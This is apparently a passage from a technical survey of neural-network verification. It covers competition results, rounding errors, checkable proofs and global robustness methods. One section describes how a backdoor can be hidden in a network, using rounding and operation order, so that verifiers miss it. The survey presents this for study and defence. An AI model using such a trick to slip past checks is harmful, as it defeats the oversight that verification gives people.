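Under the rules Ladner and colleagues describe, the organisers ran each tool on a rented machine. Each team chose from three types of equal cost, two with a graphics processor and one with more processor cores instead. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for an incorrect answer, and earned nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. The best tool on each benchmark then received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 queries counted as much as one with 1,080. Time limits averaged about 141 seconds per query.

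α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, came first and decided 3,164 queries (94%). Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers, Wehbe and Bak, built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It combines known methods, including zonotopes, linear bounds and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors. PyRAT was third with 2,679.

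Kaulen entered a minimal tool, SuperSimple, to show how far basic methods go. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and leaves the query undecided if all three fail. On a machine without a graphics processor, it decided 1,551 queries (46%). It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 and 1,982. A standard attack was therefore enough to find most of the counterexamples, but most of the proofs needed a search.

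In 2025, α,β-CROWN decided 2,575 queries in the main track, according to Kaulen and colleagues. All 16 of that track's benchmarks returned in 2026, some in a new version, and α,β-CROWN decided 2,615 of their 2,709 queries, or 97%. The small increase doesn't measure progress, because some of the queries changed, but the high share decided shows that the older benchmarks leave the best tool little room to improve. On the eight benchmarks added in 2026, α,β-CROWN decided 549 of 664 queries, or 83%.

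Six of the nine organisers belong to competing teams, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks. The results and scoring scripts are public, so others can check the scores.

### Which queries the totals count

Almost a third of the queries come from safeNLP, a benchmark whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on safeNLP and seven other benchmarks.

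| Benchmark | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Not decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 300 ReLUs | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP, 128 ReLUs | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, residual network | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Networks with certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
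| VGG-16, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The proposers often selected queries by difficulty, so these percentages don't estimate how many ordinary images a verifier can handle. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, they removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, which explains why SuperSimple proved nothing on either benchmark. For the networks with certified training, Kaulen deliberately included 18 queries on which α,β-CROWN had timed out after 1,000 seconds.

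No tool proved any of the traffic-sign queries. The networks in those queries restrict most of their weights and activations to −1 or 1, so their outputs change in jumps.

Some benchmarks are relatively easy despite their large networks because the perturbations are so small. MetaRoom uses convolutional networks with up to 7.4 million parameters to recognise objects in a room while the camera moves. α,β-CROWN decided 99 of its 100 queries, in which the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by about 0.00025 degrees.

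Different tools also solve different queries, which a ranking by total score doesn't show. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers on 79 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.012. For ReLU networks trained on MNIST, 1,913 of 2,500 queries were decided by at least one of the five CPU verifiers, but only 42 were decided by all five. For the three GPU verifiers, the figures were 2,308 and 948. The verifiers date from 2022 or earlier, but the results suggest that it is worth trying more than one tool on a hard query.

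König used default settings, as most users would. Competition teams see the benchmarks in advance and can tune their tools for each one, so a new user may get worse results than the teams did.

### How large are the networks?

VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, is by far the largest network in the table. Some of its queries allow all 150,528 input values to change, but others allow only one pixel to change. The network's first layer applies 64 filters to patches of 3 × 3 pixels, so one pixel affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons. The effect spreads in later layers, but the verifier still starts with a much smaller problem than you would expect for a network with 138 million parameters.

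The transformers in the table, by contrast, are tiny. The two in the benchmark have about 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, while the base version of the standard vision transformer has about 86 million. They have two and three layers instead of 12, and three attention heads (parallel attention operations) in each layer instead of 12. The benchmark's proposers replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed affine map once training ends. The two networks classify only 59.78% and 62.21% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly. Even at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 queries undecided. A separate benchmark of image generators also includes vision transformers. Its networks have 500,000 to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

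In the safeNLP text benchmark, verifiers check only the last step of classification. A language model first turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then classifies a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's proposers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. A certificate covers every point in that box, but it doesn't cover the language model, and a rewording the proposers didn't generate may fall outside the box.

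None of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe generates text. The developers of NeuralSAT have started work on networks that do with ZonoGPT (2026), which they present as a step towards representing sets of values inside large GPT models.

### When the program rounds its numbers

A proof about the real-valued network may not hold for the program that runs it, because the program rounds after almost every operation. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps about seven significant decimal digits (24 binary digits) of each number.

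A small change to the two-input network shows how this can defeat a correct proof. The modified classifier adds 8,388,608 (2^23) to the margin m(x), subtracts the same number, and returns class A if the result is above 0.1. In real arithmetic, the addition and subtraction cancel. Since m(x) is at least 0.4 on the ball of radius 0.3 around (1, 0.5), the modified classifier provably returns A everywhere on that ball.

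But single precision has no fractions between 2^23 and 2^24, so adding the large number rounds m(x) to a whole number:

| Input | m(x) | After adding 2^23 | After subtracting 2^23 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 8,388,609 | 1 | A |
| (1, 0.2) | 0.4 | 8,388,608 | 0 | B |

The program returns the right class at the given input and the wrong one at another point in the certified ball.

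Someone who wants to deceive a verifier could build this network, though ordinary training wouldn't produce it. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues showed in 2021 that a backdoor can be hidden in a network so that a complete verifier misses it because of rounding errors in its own arithmetic. Adding very small random changes to the weights defeated that attack, but they expected others to be possible.

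In 2021, Jia and Rinard showed that networks with ordinary weights are vulnerable too. They looked for inputs at which a complete verifier only just certified the network, and found nearby images that the running program misclassified. Such cases are much more limited because they require a margin close to zero somewhere in the ball.

### What careful rounding can and cannot fix

A verifier can keep its bounds valid despite its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which is called outward rounding. The bounds become slightly looser but still hold for the real-valued network. The fast matrix routines on graphics processors usually round to the nearest number instead, so outward rounding can make a verifier much slower. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only when their tool runs on an ordinary processor, and in 2026 they entered it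 in a competition on a machine with a graphics processor.

Outward rounding would not have prevented the false certificate in the example. A verifier using double precision (53 binary digits) would lower its bound of 0.4 on m(x) by about a billionth and still prove the claim, which is true of the real-valued function. The error occurs only in the deployed program.

Szász and colleagues focus on this distinction. They built networks that detect the program's numerical precision or order of operations and change their output accordingly. In single precision, for example, 10^8 + 1 − 10^8 gives 0 if the program works from left to right, but 1 if it first cancels the two large numbers. A network can use this difference to trigger hidden behaviour. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such attacks.

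One remedy is to bound the program's rounding error and require the margin to exceed it. If a neuron adds n products w_i·x_i in single precision, its error is at most about

n × 6 × 10^−8 × Σ|w_i·x_i|,

whatever the order of addition. For 1,000 products whose absolute values sum to 30, this is 0.0018. In the example with 2^23, a single rounding can be off by as much as 0.5, which is more than the 0.3 by which m(x) is certain to exceed the threshold, so this check would have exposed the problem. But later layers multiply the errors of earlier ones, as they do with interval ranges, and on a deep network the bound may exceed most margins. Szász and colleagues argue that a guarantee for the deployed program takes far more computation than one for the real-valued function.

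### When is a counterexample valid?

Rounding also makes it harder to judge a competition. In 2025, the organisers ran some counterexamples again on different hardware and got different outputs, so an input that violated the property on one machine did not violate it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice. One version required a strict violation, and the other allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The number of incorrect results depended heavily on this choice:

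| Tool | Strict | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

A tolerance can make a correct proof look wrong. Suppose the smallest margin in the ball is half a millionth. The network is robust, but with a tolerance larger than that, an input with that margin counts as a counterexample, and every tool that proved the property gets a penalty.

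The 2026 rule avoids this. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the allowed region, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output strictly violates the property, the counterexample is correct and overrules any claimed proof. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points and the other tools get no penalty, so two contradictory answers can both earn points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since the fixed program also rounds and its results may differ from exact arithmetic in borderline cases.

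### How often are verifiers wrong?

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result in 2026. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. The other five, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright, had none.

These counts are a poor measure of soundness because they include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. Such a bug lowers the tool's score but doesn't lead anyone to trust an unsafe network. NeuralSAT's count rose from 5 to 94, even though the reports for both years list the same version of its code. Of the 94, 86 came from safeNLP, which was already in the 2025 competition. The stricter check on counterexamples may explain part of the rise.

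The counts of wrong answers can also be too low. The organisers usually don't know the true answer to a query, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For example, SobolBox uses a black-box search, which cannot give sound proofs, but it still receives credit for them. On the benchmark of image generators, which has 21 queries, α,β-CROWN proved eight, refuted 12 and left one undecided. SobolBox received credit for nine proofs, including one for the undecided query. Its answer to that query may be right, but its search did not prove it.

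The vision transformer benchmark raises the same problem on a larger scale. ACT received credit for proving all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. This could be a real advance, but the proposers had removed nearly all images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so other tools had little chance of exposing a false proof. The proposers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT did much worse on most other image benchmarks, with 35 proofs on CIFAR-100 against α,β-CROWN's 127.

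Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the α,β-CROWN team found an error in another verifier, Marabou, on the same vision transformer benchmark. Marabou passed the query to a commercial optimiser, which sometimes reported that no counterexample could exist where the developers expected one.

### Testing verifiers on queries with known answers

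SoundnessBench, which Zhou and colleagues designed for this purpose, contains planted counterexamples that strong attacks miss. A verifier that reports a proof for such a query must be wrong, even if no other tool can refute it. Zhou and colleagues report that the benchmark exposed bugs in leading verifiers. The 2026 competition used a new version with 60 queries on two networks:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect |
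|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple's PGD attack found none of the counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found at least 45. CORA also found none, but it correctly left those queries undecided. α,β-CROWN's team proposed this benchmark, yet the tool still gave one incorrect answer.

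Vibecheck's clean record is encouraging for a program written largely by an AI system. But like a network's test accuracy, the record covers only the cases tested, and a bug could still affect queries unlike any in the benchmark.

Developers can also test a verifier's intermediate results. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value lies within the range the verifier computed for it. A value outside its range proves that the verifier has a bug, but the samples can miss bugs, and ACT had ten incorrect results despite this check.

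### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, but to check a claim of robustness without trusting the verifier, we need it to output a proof.

For the two-input network at ε = 0.45, such a proof is short. In this ball x1 is at least 0.55 and x2 at least 0.05, so the first ReLU is always on. The proof splits on the second:

- If it is on, a counterexample needs 2·x2 ≤ 0. Doubling x2 ≥ 0.05 gives 2·x2 ≥ 0.1, a contradiction.
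- If it is off, a counterexample needs x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Adding the two lower limits gives x1 + x2 ≥ 0.6, again a contradiction.

The verifier only has to record the split and the multipliers, which are 2 in the first case and 1 and 1 in the second. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. A small, separate program can confirm that the cases cover the whole ball and that each contradiction holds. It can use exact fractions, so rounding in the original search doesn't matter.

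Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz added this kind of proof to Marabou in 2022. They reported that producing proofs for ACAS Xu networks succeeded in almost all cases and added little to the running time. Those networks are small, and larger searches produce much larger proofs. If a search closes 100,000 cases and stores one eight-byte multiplier for each of 5,000 neurons in every case, the proof is 4 gigabytes. The checker also needs proofs of any neuron ranges that the relaxations use, and it must recheck every case, possibly in slow exact arithmetic.

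The competition doesn't yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a long-term goal and cite newer work on producing them, including some by NeuralSAT's developers. With a checked proof, it would no longer matter whether a person or an AI system wrote the verifier. The proof would still describe the real-valued network, so we would still need a bound on the deployed program's rounding error.

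## What can be proved about all inputs at once?

Each certificate so far covers one ball, but a system in use also receives inputs outside any verified ball. A global proof would cover them in advance. The plain global definition requires robustness at every input, which no network with a class boundary can satisfy, so researchers have changed the definition to exempt inputs near the boundary.

### Abstaining when the margin is too small

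*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) allows the classifier to abstain. Its definition of global robustness requires that no two inputs within ε of each other get different classes, and an abstention counts as agreeing with every class.

A classifier can use a Lipschitz bound L to decide when to abstain, because a perturbation of length ε can't reverse a margin larger than Lε. The two-input network has L = 2 in ℓ∞, so for ε = 0.4 it should accept an input only if the margin is above 0.8 or below −0.8. It accepts x0, where the margin is 1, and abstains at (1, 0.3), where the margin is 0.6.

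This rule rejects 44% of the domain. Inputs within 0.4 of the boundary make up 40% of the domain, and the other 4% are robust inputs where the slope is lower than L. For example, (0.1, 0.6) has a margin of only 0.7 but lies 0.6 from the boundary.

A lower threshold is enough to satisfy the global definition alone. If we accept only margins larger than 0.4 in size, the margins of two accepted inputs with different classes differ by more than 0.8, so the inputs are more than 0.4 apart. We then reject only 21% of the domain. Leino and colleagues prove in general that abstaining at ε/2 gives global robustness at ε. The higher threshold also guarantees that the original network is locally robust at every accepted input.

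They build the rule into the network as an extra score for abstaining, equal to the highest score that any rival could reach relative to the predicted class after the worst perturbation. At x0 the rival scores 0.5 and can gain at most 0.8 on class A, so the extra score is 1.3. Class A scores 1.5, so the network predicts A. (Bounding the two scores separately would double the possible gain to 1.6, and the network would abstain.) Ordinary training can then include the rule. Because abstaining is never the correct answer, the loss penalises slopes that are steeper than necessary. On MNIST, a network trained this way was correct without abstaining on 63% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58.

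The proof needs no search, because L holds over the whole domain. But a classifier that always abstains also satisfies the definition, so the guarantee means little unless we know how often the classifier answers.

### Exempting predictions with low confidence

Another repair leaves the network unchanged and uses its confidence, which is the highest softmax probability. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) requires that if the confidence at x is above a threshold τ, every input within ε of x has the same class as x. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues proposed a weaker, symmetric version that compares two inputs only if the confidence at both is above τ.

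| Two inputs within ε that get different classes | Plain definition | One-sided confidence | Symmetric confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither confident | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Only one confident | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| Both confident | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

Suppose a small change to a photograph turns "dog, 95%" into "cat, 60%". At a threshold of 80%, this violates the one-sided definition but not the symmetric one. The symmetric definition is enough for a system that sends every prediction below 80% to a person, because that person would check the "cat" prediction.

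With two classes, the confidence is above τ exactly when the absolute value of the margin is above ln(τ/(1 − τ)). For the two-input network at ε = 0.4, the one-sided property holds for margins above 0.8, which means a confidence above 69%. The symmetric property already holds at a margin of 0.4, or a confidence of 60%. At τ = 65%, the inputs (1, 0.35) and (1, −0.05) have confidences of 67% and 52%, so they violate only the one-sided property, because only the first confidence is above τ.

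These are the two guarantees that abstention gave. If a classifier abstains whenever its confidence is τ or less, the symmetric property is exactly Leino and colleagues' definition. The one-sided property also makes the original network locally robust at every input the abstaining classifier accepts. Leino and colleagues compute a threshold that is certain to work, whereas a confidence threshold may not work, so a verifier has to check it. The check can be useful because the lowest threshold that works may be far below Lε when L is loose.

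However, confidence depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect robustness. Multiplying all scores by ten raises the one-sided threshold in the example from 69% to 99.97%. A threshold can also be too high for any input to reach. The margin of the original two-input network never exceeds 2, so its confidence never exceeds 88%. At τ = 90%, both properties hold for every ε, but only because they cover no inputs.

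### Two copies and a distance constraint

A verifier checks the one-sided property by searching for a violation. It makes two copies of the network, with inputs x and x′, and requires that each entry of x be within ε of the matching entry of x′, that the confidence at x exceed τ, and that the two predicted classes differ. If no pair of inputs satisfies all three constraints, the property holds for all inputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the standard language for verification queries couldn't describe several copies of a network until version 2.0, released in 2026.

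In 2024, Athavale and colleagues gave this query to Marabou, a complete verifier for piecewise linear networks. Softmax is not piecewise linear, so they replaced it with a maximum and 35 line segments. With two classes this is accurate to about one percentage point of confidence. With n classes the error can reach

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)²

plus that percentage point. This is about a third for five classes and a half for ten, so the tool can report counterexamples that the real network doesn't have.

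They tested small networks on four datasets about people. The 2024 paper reports networks of up to 50 neurons, but the 2026 paper reports at most 15 ReLUs. For a network that predicts credit risk, the tool found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 70% and proved robustness above 75%. It proved the other three networks robust for confidences above 50%, in at most 50 seconds per query. That result may reflect the networks more than the method. With two classes, every input off the boundary has a confidence above 50%, so a threshold just above 50% excludes almost no inputs. A two-class network can pass at that threshold only if its continuous inputs hardly affect the class or its scores are almost tied around the boundary.

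The same approach can check fairness, by letting x and x′ differ in a sensitive attribute. For a network that predicts reoffending, the tool took 26 seconds to find two people who differed in ethnicity and got different classes, one of them with over 99% confidence. Proving that this never happens above 99.9% confidence took almost three hours.

A verifier can also search for the lowest threshold that works. Athavale and colleagues do this by binary search over τ. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen used a mixed-integer program in 2024 to find the smallest globally robust margin. Such a program maximises the size of the margin at x over all pairs within ε that have different classes, using a binary variable for each unstable ReLU in each copy. In the two-input network, all four ReLUs are unstable over the full domain, and the smallest globally robust margin at ε = 0.4 is 0.8. Pairs such as (1, 0.399)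 and (1, −0.001) come arbitrarily close to it. If the search stops early, any threshold above the solver's current upper bound is still certain to work.

### Tracking the difference between the copies

Bounding each copy separately loses the information that their inputs are close. In the two-input network, the margin ranges from −2 to 2, so separate bounds allow the two margins to differ by 4, whatever ε is. Bounding the difference between the copies at each layer works better. At ε = 0.4, the inputs to each ReLU differ by at most 0.8 between the copies. ReLU never increases a difference, so each score also differs by at most 0.8, and the margins differ by at most 1.6, which is twice the true maximum of 0.8.

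TwoSafe, the tool that Athavale and colleagues built in 2026, does this with zonotopes. It keeps one zonotope for each copy and a third for the difference, and all three share coefficients. For x1, which ranges from 0 to 2, it starts with

x1 = 1 + 0.8·e1 + 0.2·e2
x1′ = 1 + 0.8·e1 + 0.2·e3
x1 − x1′ = 0.2·e2 − 0.2·e3.

As the coefficients vary between −1 and 1, these expressions give exactly the pairs in the domain that are at most 0.4 apart. Simpler choices fail. If both copies shared one coefficient, x1 and x1′ would always be equal and the verifier would miss every counterexample. If the coefficients were independent, the computed difference could be as large as 2. Adding a term for ε to only the second copy would let x1′ range from −0.4 to 2.4, so the verifier might reject the network because of inputs outside the domain.

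TwoSafe splits a query by halving the range of a coefficient, because cutting the domain itself would miss some pairs. For example, if it cut the domain at x1 = 1 and checked each half, it would miss the pair 0.9 and 1.1. Splitting the range of e1 at zero gives one part where x1 and x1′ lie between 0 and 1.2, and another where they lie between 0.8 and 2. The overlap ensures that every pair is in at least one part.

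For the final check, TwoSafe replaces the condition on confidence with a linear one, which requires the highest score to lead every other score by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)). Every input with confidence above τ meets this condition. With two classes the conditions are equivalent, but with more classes some inputs with lower confidence also meet the linear one. For five classes and τ = 90%, the required lead is about 2.2, and an input whose top score leads the other four by just that much has a confidence of only 69%. The verifier must prove robustness for these extra inputs too. A completed proof is still sound, but the verifier may fail to prove robustness for a network that meets the definition.

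### How far TwoSafe gets

The experiments had a limit of two hours per query and 32 GB of memory. Among the networks, LHC classifies particles at CERN, ACAS Xu chooses collision-avoidance advisories, and HAR recognises activities such as walking from wearable sensors. The times in the table are in seconds, and each is for a proof unless the table states another outcome.

| Network | ReLUs | Inputs | ε | τ | One-sided | Symmetric |
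|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 2 × 40 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.7 | timeout | timeout |
| LHC | 2 × 40 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | 58 |
| LHC | 2 × 40 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 38 |
| ACAS Xu | 6 × 50 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | 6,914 |
| ACAS Xu | 6 × 50 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 6,742 | 6,355 |
| ACAS Xu | 6 × 50 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 | 146 |
| HAR | 500 | 561 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 11 |
| HAR | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 |
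| HAR | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.8 | timeout | timeout |
| HAR | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | 11 |
| HAR | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 7 |

The Marabou-based tool ran out of memory on every HAR query. On LHC and ACAS Xu it either timed out or reported counterexamples. Athavale and colleagues manually checked the counterexamples that contradicted a TwoSafe proof and found that they were false. The Marabou-based tool was as fast as TwoSafe only on a network with seven ReLUs, where both took about two seconds.

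HAR has the most ReLUs and by far the most inputs, yet TwoSafe proved its properties in seconds without any splits, while the symmetric proof on ACAS Xu at τ = 0.6 took 168,798 splits. The networks' different depths are one likely reason. Another is that HAR was trained with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which earlier work had found to help verification. The largest network that TwoSafe verified was therefore unusually easy to verify.

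The stronger, one-sided property sometimes took less time to prove than the symmetric one, as at τ = 0.9 on LHC. Since a one-sided proof implies the symmetric property, it can make sense to try the one-sided proof first. A symmetric counterexample also violates the one-sided property, so the one-sided property is false for the HAR query that ran out of memory.

The ACAS Xu proofs have two weaknesses. They don't cover the whole domain, because three of the five inputs vary only within bands of width 0.05 to 0.08, while the other two vary over a width of 1. TwoSafe also found no input in this region whose confidence exceeds the thresholds, so the claims could be true only because they apply to no inputs. It did find such inputs for the other networks.

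Even for a perturbation of 0.01, which is 1/200 of each HAR sensor's range, TwoSafe settled only some thresholds. A global proof also has to cover every combination of 561 sensor values, most of which no moving person would produce, so a network could fail verification because of inputs that never occur.

### Branch and bound on differences

Fukuda and colleagues verify a global property that doesn't use confidence. It requires a chosen output score to differ by at most δ between any two inputs within ε of each other. Their tool, SABRE, starts from a relaxation of the difference between the two copies of the network and splits the query when the bounds are too loose.

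Suppose a neuron's inputs in the two copies differ by Δ, which lies between −0.8 and 0.8. If Δ is zero, the outputs are equal, but the basic relaxation allows them to differ by up to 0.4. SABRE splits on the sign of Δ. In each case, the difference in outputs then lies between 0 and Δ, so the outputs must be equal when Δ is zero. The split does not make either ReLU linear, since the difference can still be anything in that range. SABRE is therefore incomplete, even with unlimited time.

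On 817 queries, the relaxation alone solved 115 and SABRE's splits solved another 204, leaving about 61% open. Splitting each copy's ReLUs in the usual way instead, with the better of two selection rules on each benchmark, solved another 102 beyond the relaxation's 115. SABRE's advantage was largest on ACAS Xu, where it solved 67 additional queries and the usual splits solved at most 12. On CIFAR-10 the usual splits solved more overall, up to 31 additional queries against SABRE's 23. Their lead came from the smallest perturbations, at ε = 1/256, where they solved 16 queries and SABRE solved 5. At 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and they solved 4.

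For images, each query covers only pairs of inputs inside a box around one image, with a radius between 2/256 and 12/256. The claims are global only in the sense that both inputs can vary within that box.

### Whole domains with few inputs

Verifiers can check a whole domain much more easily when the network has few inputs and the claim concerns only one input at a time. Control certificates are an example. Suppose a controller moves a system from state x to state g(x) in one step. A certificate is a function V that is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. To show that the system approaches its target, V must satisfy

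V(g(x)) < V(x)

at every other state x. The state may consist of just two to six numbers, such as positions and speeds. V appears twice in the condition, but x is the only unknown, so a single state can refute the claim. The two sides become equal at the target, and verifiers usually leave out a small region around it, much as the global robustness definitions exempt inputs near a class boundary.

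Such control queries are feasible because the verifier can divide the input domain into boxes. Cutting each input's range into 20 parts gives 400 boxes for two inputs and 64 million for six, and branch and bound can use far fewer. Many neurons may be unstable over the full domain, but they become stable as the boxes shrink. Local queries on images, by contrast, rely on most neurons being stable in a small ball.

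Having few input variables helps less when a query compares two points. A robustness query for ACAS Xu has ten unknowns instead of five, five for each point, which may be partly why TwoSafe needed so many splits even on a small part of the domain.

### Do proofs at test points tell us about unseen inputs?

Certificates at test points prove nothing about inputs outside their balls. But if the test set is a random sample, its certified accuracy estimates the certified accuracy on future inputs from the same source. For a certified accuracy of 66% on 10,000 images, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about one percentage point. With 100 images, it would be about nine points.

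Even if all 10,000 images had certificates, we could conclude only that the verifier would fail on at most about 0.03% of future images, again at 95% confidence, and we wouldn't know which ones. The estimate also holds only if future images come from the same source as the test images. If one image in ten comes from a new kind of camera, the test set gives no evidence about that tenth.

A system can avoid relying on this estimate by certifying each input when it arrives, as Leino and colleagues' abstaining classifier does. This works even if someone has already perturbed the input. If the system accepts x′ with a certificate of radius ε, every input within ε of x′ has the same predicted class, including the original if the perturbation was no larger than ε.

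An attacker can still make the system abstain. In the two-input network at ε = 0.4, x0 passes, but a perturbation of 0.4 can move it to (1, 0.1), where the margin is only 0.2. The original margin would have to exceed 1.6 to guarantee that no such perturbation causes an abstention. The certificate also doesn't show that the predicted class is correct. We can check that for a test image, whose label we know, but usually not for a new input.
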